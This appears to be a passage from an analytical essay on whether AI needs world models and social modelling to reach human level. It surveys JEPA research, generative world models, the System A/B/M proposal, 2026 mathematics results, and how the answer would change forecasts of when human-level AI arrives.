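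These results make JEPA look more like an LLM than LeCun's criticism of LLMs would suggest, since it also improves with more computing power. It may also be running short of data. For real-robot video, the fitted lower limit on error, *E*, is 0.218, and the formula gives an error of about 0.23 at 10²² operations and 0.22 at 10²³. Training on longer predictions lowered this limit, but Zholus and colleagues expect further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data.

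LeCun is pursuing the idea at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that it had raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. It has so far produced research papers, and most of those by its staff also listed earlier employers, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). The same article presents RoboJEPA as AMI's work, but the RoboJEPA paper credits Meta and two research groups in Montreal.

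*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of AMI's own research, and all five of its authors list the company as an affiliation. It stacks several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first stage of that route becomes the goal for the next level down. The bottom level chooses the movements. In a simulated maze, a four-legged "ant" reached its destination in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three. The upper levels retained the ant's position but lost most of the detail about its legs, much as a person planning a walk across town doesn't think about each step.

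### What the predictions leave out

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes JEPA as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant", but predictable aspects are not always relevant. When Zhang and colleagues trained H-JEPA on video of real robots in many different rooms, its plans were no better than keeping the arm still. The room was easy to predict because it didn't change within a clip, so the encoder represented the room and ignored the arm. The researchers fixed this by also training the network to infer the action taken between two successive representations. They compared the new plans with recorded movements by human operators, but have not yet tested them on a moving robot.

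Encoding can also lose information about motion. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, and a single frame doesn't show whether a ball is rising or falling. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports a "velocity blind spot" in released JEPA models and proposes a version that represents position and motion separately. The predictor can still infer some motion by comparing frames, so the problem depends on how many earlier frames it receives.

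A more basic limitation is that these models predict one future. In the forked tube that Redshaw and Suddendorf used with children and apes, a ball can fall from the left exit or the right. If the two outcomes are equally likely and are coded as −1 and +1, a network trained to minimise squared error, as LeWorldModel is, does best by predicting 0, halfway between the exits, where the ball never falls. Its average squared error is then 1, compared with 2 if it always predicts the same exit. A representation made of many numbers could contain traces of both outcomes, but nothing would mark them as alternatives. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts probabilities. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

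It is also unclear how much of V-JEPA's success comes from not predicting pixels. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder to predict pixels, froze it, and then trained a second to predict the first's representations. They report that, with the same amount of computing power, the second encoder did better than V-JEPA 2's on tests of video understanding. Predicting representations still contributed, but predicting pixels worked well as the first step.

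### Models that generate the world as video

Other researchers do train models to generate every pixel. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, creates a world from a written description and lets a person move around in it for a few minutes. It draws 24 frames a second in response to the person's movements, and a room usually looks the same when they return. DeepMind has also put AI agents into these worlds to carry out tasks.

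Generated video has some advantages over JEPA's representations. People can watch what the model predicts and notice mistakes, whereas Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate network to turn RoboJEPA's predictions into pictures. A model like Genie 3 can also keep generating new environments for an agent to practise in.

The main disadvantage for planning is slowness. In the tests by Assran and colleagues, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each movement and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Cosmos also evaluated only a tenth as many possibilities, so it took about 150 times as long to simulate each one. This is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about which model represents the world better, because the team that built V-JEPA 2 also adapted Cosmos for the comparison and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. They did not test Genie 3.

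AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) claims that generative approaches "do not work well" for much of the data that comes from real sensors. That is too strong, given what Genie 3 can do. Dreamer also blurs the distinction between generative and non-generative approaches, since most versions learn by reconstructing images but predict the future in a compact representation. LeCun's objection is stronger for planning, because a video can look realistic as long as it shows something that could happen, while planning requires predicting what would happen after a particular action.

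### Systems A, B and M

V-JEPA 2 learned from video that people had selected, in stages that people had designed, and it stopped learning when they deployed it. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) want machines to take over these decisions. A toddler with a new toy may try things at random, watch another child, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and daydream about what to do with it, and nobody has to tell the toddler when to switch.

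The proposal has three parts. The first, System A, learns by observation, as infants do when they get better at telling apart the sounds of their own language. The second, System B, learns by acting and seeing the result, as infants do when they learn to walk. A's predictions let B plan instead of trying everything, and B can look for experiences that A would learn from. A's prediction errors can also be used to reward B for exploring what A can't yet predict, which is a simple form of curiosity.

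System M decides which of them should be learning, and from what. It monitors signals such as prediction error, uncertainty, pain and the sight of a face, and connects or disconnects A, B and a memory of past events. Dupoux and colleagues think that M could stay fixed for life and still make two more advanced ways of learning possible:

- **Communication.** When somebody points, makes eye contact or gives an instruction, M directs A or B to learn from it. How much they learn from one event depends on how far the learner trusts the teacher.
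- **Imagination.** M disconnects the senses and the muscles, supplies A and B with memories, and lets them try out actions in A's model of the world. They then learn from the imagined attempts that succeed. Dupoux and colleagues cite work by Suddendorf, Corballis and Redshaw as evidence that people and some animals plan in this way.

They call the design a blueprint, and much of it doesn't exist yet.

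| Part | What researchers have built | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| System A | V-JEPA 2, LLM pretraining | Choosing its own data |
| System B | Reinforcement-learning agents | Learning new skills from little experience |
| A and B together | MuZero, Dreamer, V-JEPA 2-AC | Switching freely between ways of learning |
| System M | Separate pieces, such as replaying surprising memories more often | One controller for the whole system |
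| Communication | Training on data and ratings that people supply | Choosing teachers and judging whether to trust them |
| Imagination | Dreamer's practice, on a schedule that engineers set | Deciding when and what to imagine |

Building the parts together is difficult because each depends on the others. A needs the experiences that B collects, B needs A's predictions, and M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues suggest copying evolution. A program would create an agent with some initial settings, let it live and learn in a simulated world, score its whole life, and use the score to improve the settings for the next generation. But each life provides only one score, and they expect the method to need millions of lives. If each life took an hour to simulate, a million would take 114 years on one machine, so the method would need very fast simulators and many machines.

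The claim that present systems learn "essentially nothing" after deployment is also disputable. Their weights don't change, but GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and used them on later levels. Dupoux and colleagues would probably reply that the model itself hasn't changed afterwards, and that people still decided how it would learn.

### Control theory, psychology and other people

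The planning loop in V-JEPA 2-AC comes from engineering. It chooses the best sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and oil refineries were using it by the late 1970s. Dupoux and colleagues describe their proposal as an extension of adaptive control, in which a controller corrects its model of a machine while the machine is running.

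Cognition research contributed the more general idea that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out alternatives. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested this in 1943, and Assran and colleagues cite him as part of their motivation. Psychologists also supplied some of the tests. Maes and colleagues checked whether LeWorldModel's prediction error rose for physically impossible events, just as researchers check whether infants look surprised by them. But an engineer who had never read any psychology could have written much the same planning code. The A, B and M proposal takes far more of its structure from research on children and animals, but nobody has built System M, its most distinctive part. So the success of these planners is not much evidence that copying human cognition makes better machines.

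Existing systems do little social modelling. In Go, MuZero predicts its opponent's replies with the same network it uses for its own moves, which works when the opponent has similar skill and also wants to win. V-JEPA 2 comes closer by predicting what people in kitchen videos will do one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action about 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the best earlier system. But a network doesn't need to represent a person's beliefs to predict that someone at a dirty sink will wash it. A better test would be whether it can predict that a cook will look for the salt in the cupboard where she left it, when she doesn't know that somebody has moved it.

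JEPA's main principle may work against social modelling, because other agents are among the hardest things to predict. In one of H-JEPA's simulated environments, a distracting dot moved smoothly but sometimes jumped to a random place, and the upper levels largely stopped representing it. Ignoring the dot was useful because it didn't matter, but a rival or a colleague can be just as unpredictable over a long period, and a planner that left them out would make bad plans.

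Toddlers stood out from apes in learning from a demonstration, and communication in the A, B and M proposal is a better match for that skill. An imitator has to translate the movements it sees into movements of its own body, or work out the goal and reach it another way. Most robot training avoids this problem because people steer the robot's own arm and the robot learns from the recording. Dupoux and colleagues want machines that could learn the same skills by watching videos of people. Such machines would need some ability to work out what a demonstrator is trying to do.

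## Can present methods acquire these capacities or do without them?

Step 3 of the argument claims that present machine learning can neither acquire social modelling and mental simulation nor reach human-level AI without them. Humans may need these capacities for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as a small working memory or slow nerve cells, so even if humans need them, human-level AI might not.

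Strong human chess players recognise thousands of familiar patterns and have time to examine only a few moves in depth. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and needed much less of a grandmaster's judgment. A machine can therefore play chess well without all the abilities a human player needs.

Some problems do require particular capacities, though. Deep Blue still had to calculate what could happen after each move, because a move's value depends on what can follow it. Richens and colleagues proved a more general result, that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A similar argument applies to modelling other minds, since nobody can reliably tell a colleague what she needs to know without some idea of what she already knows.

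This reply shows that a machine must do certain jobs, but not that it must do them as people do, or that engineers must build the ability in. To defend step 3, someone would have to show that present systems can't learn these jobs from data, do them with a tool, or get the same results another way.

### Learning the capacities from text

People often write about why others behave as they do and what might have happened instead, so a network that can follow such reasoning will predict text better. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective naming the murderer. To predict the name, a network has to use what the book has revealed about who was where, what each suspect wanted and who lied.

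Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, thinks that training on prediction leads LLMs to rediscover human ways of thinking. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Sripada listed effects that psychologists found in people decades ago and that LLMs also show. People and LLMs both recall the first and last words in a list best. Both also easily misread "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that the horse somebody raced past the barn fell.

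Sripada's lab looked for the cause of one such effect inside Gemma 2B, a small model that Google had trained only to predict text. After "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is", the model tends to continue with "red". The researchers added a rule that swapped red and blue, so the right answer became "blue". They found that some pathways in the network produced the habitual answer and others applied the rule. Making the rule very long weakened the pathways that applied it, and hurt performance only when the rule and the habit disagreed. People face a similar conflict in the Stroop task, where they might have to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue.

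If Sripada is right, present training can produce parts of the human design without anyone building them in. But some of the similarities may have other causes. In a transformer, every later position can draw on the first word of a list, which might give that word extra influence for reasons unrelated to human memory. The effects also concern language, memory and attention, and none requires modelling what another person believes.

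Carroll raised a harder example, in which somebody who is 500 feet from a car wash wants their car washed and asks whether to walk or drive. According to Carroll, LLMs recommend walking. Anyone who imagined arriving on foot would notice that the car was still at home. Sripada hadn't heard the question before and nearly gave the same answer, so a quick mistake doesn't show that a mind can't simulate. But the example illustrates the main objection to learning from text. Writers often recommend walking short distances, and they rarely explain that a car wash requires a car, because every reader can work that out.

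Further training can fill some of these gaps. In the persuasion games, o3 disclosed facts before finding out what its target knew. A program can easily score these games, so developers could train a model to ask first. It is less clear whether the habit would carry over to conversations that nobody scores.

### Adding a simulator or a program

A network doesn't have to contain a capacity if it can use a tool that supplies it. In 2022 Ruibo Liu and colleagues at Google tested this with questions about simple physics. One language model turned each question into code for a physics engine, and a second received the question and the simulation's result. The simulation results raised accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points without worked examples and 46 points with them. Small models with the simulator did about as well as models 100 times larger without it.

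An agent can use another LLM to predict people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had an LLM use each transcript to predict that person's survey answers. The participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers. The LLM matched their first answers 85% as accurately as their own second answers did. An agent could test a message on such a stand-in before sending it, or ask the person directly what they think.

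However, a tool only helps if the system can identify when it needs one and what to put into it. All of Liu's questions were about physics, and the researchers had trained the first model to write code for those kinds of scene. Nothing in the car-wash question suggests running a simulation. An agent that simulates a meeting also has to decide in advance whether it matters that two attendees dislike each other. Deciding what to include is a large part of imagining a situation well. GPT-6 Astra chose what to include for itself when it wrote programs to model unfamiliar games, but those games had much neater rules than a workplace does.

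### Getting the result another way

Machines can also get the benefit of a capacity without using it during the task itself. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to play chess without looking ahead. Stockfish, a conventional program that searches through possible moves, rated the moves available in each position from 10 million games. The transformer learned to predict these ratings, about 15 billion in all, and reached a grandmaster's rating against people in fast online games.

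The transformer didn't have to simulate because Stockfish had already done so. If somebody changed how knights move, a program that searches could apply the new rule at once, while the transformer would probably need new ratings to train on. LLMs may owe some of their ability to the same process, since people did the imagining and wrote down their conclusions. Learning from those conclusions works well as long as they still apply.

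AI can also do some tasks without social modelling. The models in Hackenburg's study, for example, could persuade people without tailoring their messages to each reader. But that only works when the same message suits most people. This approach wouldn't help a manager find out why a particular employee is about to resign.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread among the whole numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

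It was one of several such results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) records that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large *n* × *n* tables of numbers therefore takes about *n*^2.25 operations.

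Nobody based the design of these systems on a theory of how people understand each other, yet they can do some of the hardest intellectual work. This rules out the broadest version of step 3.

A defender of step 3 could reply that Alpöge supplied what Claude lacked, since the work took months of expert guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting with an easier version of the problem, and says that Claude came up with a key idea near the end. But people contributed far less to other results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's method with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In August a team of Claude agents at Anthropic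 translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem.

The systems probably relied on mental simulation too. Mathematicians constantly suppose that something is true and work out the consequences, which is abstract hypothetical reasoning. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* documents three and a half hours of such work by a Claude agent in August. Another Claude agent had told it to develop a particular idea about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. It found that the idea didn't work, then got a result by using the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. This is better evidence that present methods can acquire abstract simulation than that they can do without it.

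Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius. He proposes letting AI systems act in simulated worlds to gain physical intuition before they derive formulas, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. After the results of 2026, it is hard to accept that original mathematics requires this, though new theories in physics might still require it.

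Proving a theorem does not test social modelling, because a proof is correct whatever anybody believes, but explaining the proof does. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. To explain the proof well, a machine would need to judge what its readers already understood and where they would get lost.

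### Robots, easy questions and work that is hard to score

LeCun accepts that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but he said in Paris in July 2026 that they won't lead to real intelligence, according to Dina. He usually cites robots and self-driving cars as evidence. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports the same contrast from October, between AI that can prove theorems and robots that still struggle with household tasks a 10-year-old can do without training. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that weak generalisation was the biggest bottleneck for robots, according to 上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026).

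LeCun has often pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles of practice, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. Slow learning has still not prevented useful driving. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the company can copy whatever one car learns to all of them, though they operate only in chosen areas and remote staff help them with unusual situations. Household robots would have to deal with many more kinds of situation, and nobody has a record of human hand movements comparable to the text on the internet. Their slow progress might come from this shortage of data, from clumsy hardware or from a missing capacity, and LeCun's example doesn't show which.

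Tenenbaum points to uneven ability within LLMs, citing GPT-5.2's poor score on a mathematics contest for third and fourth graders and the performance of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In December 2024, o1 matched the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME but couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully. The tic-tac-toe example is now weak, because GPT-6 Astra works out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people need. The GPT-5.2 result is more recent, but contests for that age often rely on pictures, so the low score could come from poor vision as easily as from poor reasoning. Both models have been superseded, so these examples provide little evidence about the best models in December 2026.

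A different kind of unevenness may last longer. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning helps explain this gap. The proof checker Lean rejects a wrong proof at once, so a model can fail thousands of times and learn from its few successes. Nobody can score a plan to reorganise a hospital that way, because the results take years, depend on much besides the plan, and are judged differently by doctors, patients and managers.

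Much work that requires social modelling is open-ended in this sense, so step 3 is most plausible here. But the gap is better evidence about what developers can train for than about what a neural network can represent. Some social tasks have clear outcomes, such as the price two people agree on in a negotiation. A cognition-based system would also need a way to find out whether its hospital plan was good, so its advantage would have to be learning from far fewer attempts.

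### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their systems. He wrote that this helps at first, but that more general methods that can use more computing power later overtake those systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the two general methods he names are search and learning.

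On this view, a built-in theory of mind or physics engine would help a system for a few years and then limit it. EMPA's history fits that pattern, since Astra now learns unfamiliar games quickly without EMPA's built-in ideas.

Critics of the essay replied that successful general methods also contain human ideas. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point within days, citing the convolutional networks that LeCun developed for vision. These networks look for the same features in every part of an image, so they don't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in the left corner and the right. The idea came partly from research on animals' visual systems. Tenenbaum has a further answer. For an AI to grow up as he proposes, engineers must build in a way of making and using models, not a list of facts about the world. The inference procedure in a probabilistic program is itself a kind of search,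 and it gets more accurate with more computing power.

Sutton doesn't think the lesson favours LLMs in any simple way. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that depend on human text. So he agrees with LeCun that AI needs to predict the consequences of its actions, but would object to copying a psychologist's account of how people do it.

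The bitter lesson is also drawn from problems where researchers could obtain plenty of data or generate it by self-play. More computing power helps less when experience is scarce, which is where people seem to have their clearest advantage.

### How much experience a child needs

The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. At that rate a four-year-old has heard about 30 million. An LLM trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed roughly 15 trillion words, about 500,000 times as many as the four-year-old.

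LeCun's calculation, which IT之家 reports, makes the difference disappear. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

At three bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

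The two comparisons give different results because bytes measure the size of a signal, not how much anyone can learn from it. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a wall for one minute receives 120 megabytes, about the same amount as in all the words the child has heard in four years. What people see changes little from one moment to the next, while writers select and condense what they know.

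Children who are blind from birth get none of this visual data. They still learn to talk, reason and understand other people, though some of these abilities may develop later. Human intelligence therefore doesn't require 100 terabytes of video. But these children have touch and hearing, so their success doesn't show that text would be enough.

LeCun and Tenenbaum both criticise reliance on LLMs, but they draw opposite conclusions from how children learn. LeCun thinks children receive a huge amount of sensory data that LLMs lack, so machines need to learn from such data. Tenenbaum thinks children learn a lot from very little data because their brains can build models of the world from the start. His explanation better fits the fact that blind children learn about the world without visual data. It also better fits the results of V-JEPA 2, which trained on far more hours of video than a four-year-old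 has of visual experience but did not gain a four-year-old's understanding.

Whatever children start with must also be compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than 800 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. It could not hold a large store of facts, so evolution must have supplied mainly a structure and some ways of learning. This shows that a far more data-efficient design is possible, but gives engineers little idea of what it is.

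Ordinary networks can learn a surprising amount from a child's experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera that a single child had worn at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said. Given a common word such as "ball", the network picked the matching picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Several entries to BabyLM learned much of English grammar from 100 million words or fewer. These networks had no built-in knowledge of objects or people, so Tenenbaum's kind of starting structure isn't necessary for everything that children learn. But working out what somebody believes is very different from recognising a ball or forming a grammatical sentence.

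Present systems need most of their data during training and can then learn new things quickly. In Sripada's example, a prompt gives Einstein's nationality as German and Gandhi's as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie is". An LLM completes it with a nationality after only those two examples, without any change to its weights. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is a much more impressive case. So a very inefficient training process can produce an efficient learner, at least for tasks that fit in the context window.

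The harder problem is learning a job over months or years. A new employee finds out which customers exaggerate and which rules nobody follows, and remembers this without having to reread it. A present system can keep notes, or its developers can retrain it, and any number of copies can then share what one of them learned. That may be enough for jobs that are similar from one workplace to the next. The strongest remaining reason to want a different design is that a system that could learn from a few demonstrations would have a large advantage in jobs that depend on local knowledge, where nobody has written much down and mistakes have serious consequences.

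## What each answer implies for when human-level AI arrives

Step 4 is the claim that timelines should change, but a forecaster could accept the first three steps without knowing by how much. If human-level AI needs a different design, the date depends on when somebody finds that design and how long it takes to build. If present methods would also reach human level, a different design changes the date only if it gets there sooner.

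That leaves four possible outcomes. The dates in this table are invented, on the assumption that present methods would reach human-level AI in 2034 if they can reach it at all.

| Outcome | Can present methods get there? | Somebody finds a new design | Time to build it | Human-level AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Yes | 2036 | 3 years | 2034 |
| Delay | No | 2038 | 6 years | 2044 |
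| Sudden arrival | No | 2038 | A few months | 2038 |
| Earlier arrival | Yes | 2029 | 1 year | 2030 |

Delay and sudden arrival both involve waiting for the idea, but they give very different amounts of warning. People can watch the new design improve for six years in the second row, whereas in the third it goes from a laboratory curiosity to human level within months. An early arrival could also be sudden if the new design were cheap and quick to develop.

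### How long a missing idea might take

The blogger Scott Alexander addresses the second row in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Some people argue that LLMs can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, or roughly human-level AI), that AGI needs a new "paradigm", and that it is therefore too far away to worry about. Alexander accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but rejects the third.

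The calculation uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. The transformer appeared in 2017 and the field has gone nine years without another advance of that size, so the rule suggests a wait of about nine more.

The same rule gives the chance of a shorter wait. Assume that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between one big advance and the next. If *T* years have already passed, the next advance comes within *t* years only if at least *T*/(*t* + *T*) of the gap is over. The chance of that is

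Pr(next advance within *t* years) = *t* / (*t* + *T*).

With *T* = 9, the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. If the missing idea is as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, *T* is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even somebody who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of appearing in the next three to five years, which is about when many believers in LLMs expect AGI.

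The answer depends heavily on which past advance counts as the right size.

| Last advance of the required size | *T* | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

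LeCun's alternative to LLMs is still deep learning, so 9 is a reasonable choice for somebody who agrees with him. Somebody who thinks AI needs a way of learning unlike that of any existing network should probably choose 16 or more. The rule may not apply to Tenenbaum's hybrids, because working prototypes already exist and the remaining question is how long they would take to develop. Somebody may also have already published the missing idea without many people recognising its importance. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate sentences, and few people saw what it would lead to.

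The rule is also questionable because it uses only the time since the last advance. Each year without success makes the expected wait longer, so the chance of an advance in the coming year falls from 10% when *T* is 9 to 5% after ten more years of failure. If researchers were working through a limited number of possibilities, the chance would rise instead. If advances arrived at random at a steady average rate of one every nine years, the chance would be 28% within three years, 63% within nine and 95% within 27, compared with 25%, 50% and 75% under Alexander's rule. The two sets of estimates are similar for the next few years but differ widely in the long run, so the rule's 25% is more trustworthy than its long-run estimates.

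Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests. Easy discoveries get used up, but fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, and AI has attracted them at an unprecedented rate. However, the next advance as big as the transformer might not be the one that human-level AI needs. If only half of such advances would be suitable, the chance of a suitable one within three years falls to not much more than 12.5%.

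Building the new system could be quick. Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up, and the data centres now exist. Alexander expects companies to ignore new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stalled, the companies would spend "a few months of confusion" trying existing proposals, and progress would then resume.

A few months seems optimistic. Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that AI may need continual learning, in which a system keeps updating its own network as it works. They said this requires a different architecture, which further training can't add to an LLM. One of them agreed with Alexander that the companies won't put their full effort into the search until scaling stalls. But then much of the search would begin only when Alexander expects it to be nearly over. The available proposals are also at an early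 stage. Nobody has built System M, for example, or tested H-JEPA on a moving robot.

### Combining the two cases

Most forecasters aren't sure whether present methods are enough, so they need to combine both possibilities. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 60% chance of human-level AI within five years if present methods suffice. If they don't, somebody has to find a new design and then spend two years building it, so the discovery has to come within three years. With *T* = 9, the chance of that is 25%. A forecaster who thinks the two cases equally likely should say

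0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25% = 42.5%.

| Change to the example | Chance if a new design is needed | Overall chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 42.5% |
| Present methods are 80% likely to suffice | 25% | 53% |
| Present methods are 20% likely to suffice | 25% | 32% |
| The new design takes four years to build | 10% | 35% |
| *T* = 16 | 16% | 38% |
| *T* = 2 | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, a forecaster who is certain that LLMs will never be enough could give the same five-year forecast as one who is certain that they will be.

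The effect on the chance of a long wait is larger. Suppose that if present methods suffice, there is a 3% chance that human-level AI takes more than 25 years. If it needs a new design, the rule puts that chance at 28%. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is about 16%, roughly five times the original 3%.

The example so far leaves out the possibility that somebody might find and build a better design before present methods succeed. Suppose a forecaster starts at 60% for success within five years, assuming that present methods suffice and have no rivals. If a new route has the same 25% chance as before, independent of present methods, the chance that at least one succeeds in that time is 1 − 0.4 × 0.75, or 70%. Allowing both for a rival and for the possibility that present methods don't suffice should raise the original forecast if the forecaster is more than 78% sure that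 they do, and lower it otherwise. So people who agree that a better design is possible can reasonably move their timelines in opposite directions.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Steven Byrnes expects the third outcome. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) forecasts that a new, brain-like kind of AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", so between 2030 and 2050. Byrnes believes LLMs will never reach human level, whatever developers add to them. Counted from 2026, Alexander's rule with *T* = 9 puts more probability outside Byrnes's range, with a 31% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 27% chance after 2050.

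Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. With this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. The same design lets a person learn to steer an unfamiliar robot with a few hours of practice. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody yet understands and that LLMs don't have.

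Three estimates make the arrival sudden.

- **Computing power.** Byrnes guesses that training a system to human level would take about one gaming graphics card, and 1,000 times less computing than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could do that in 23 days.
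- **Research.** Once the new design does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.
- **Time.** This last stage would take somewhere between no time at all and two years.

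Byrnes defends the research estimate, the most surprising one, by comparing two ways of learning. An LLM imitates human text, so it becomes useful early, but getting it beyond what people know is then harder. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. For most of its development it would be much less useful than an LLM, so few people would pay attention to it. But a system that could reach human understanding this way could go past it by the same method, and its developers could also make it larger, run it faster and copy it.

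In a different argument from the one that began with Suddendorf and Bennett, Byrnes attributes human competence to the cortex's general learning algorithm and treats social instincts as motivations that make people want friendship and approval. A machine with the algorithm but without those instincts could learn to predict people very well and not care about them at all. If Byrnes is right, engineers don't need to build in social modelling to reach human level, because a good enough learner would acquire it. Social instincts would affect the machine's motivations but have little effect on when human-level AI arrived.

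### Why the last stage might take longer

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that a weak version of the new design would come before the strong one. Developers would combine it with LLMs as soon as it helped, and would run it on huge clusters long before it was efficient enough for a gaming card. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence, somebody with far more hardware would have trained a system that could automate much of AI research. The change could still be fast, but people would have warning.

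A simple core also doesn't guarantee quick development. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but turning that core into useful systems took years of research. Game-playing programs took many years to improve from good amateur to champion level. For Go, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing power.

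Another commenter used evolution to argue for gradual progress. Evolution can only keep changes that help straight away, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, and engineers should be able to benefit from them one at a time too. A third replied that engineers may not find these innovations in the same order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in place, although its inventors improved it step by step. Both gradual and sudden progress are possible, so the evolutionary argument doesn't settle how sudden the change would be.

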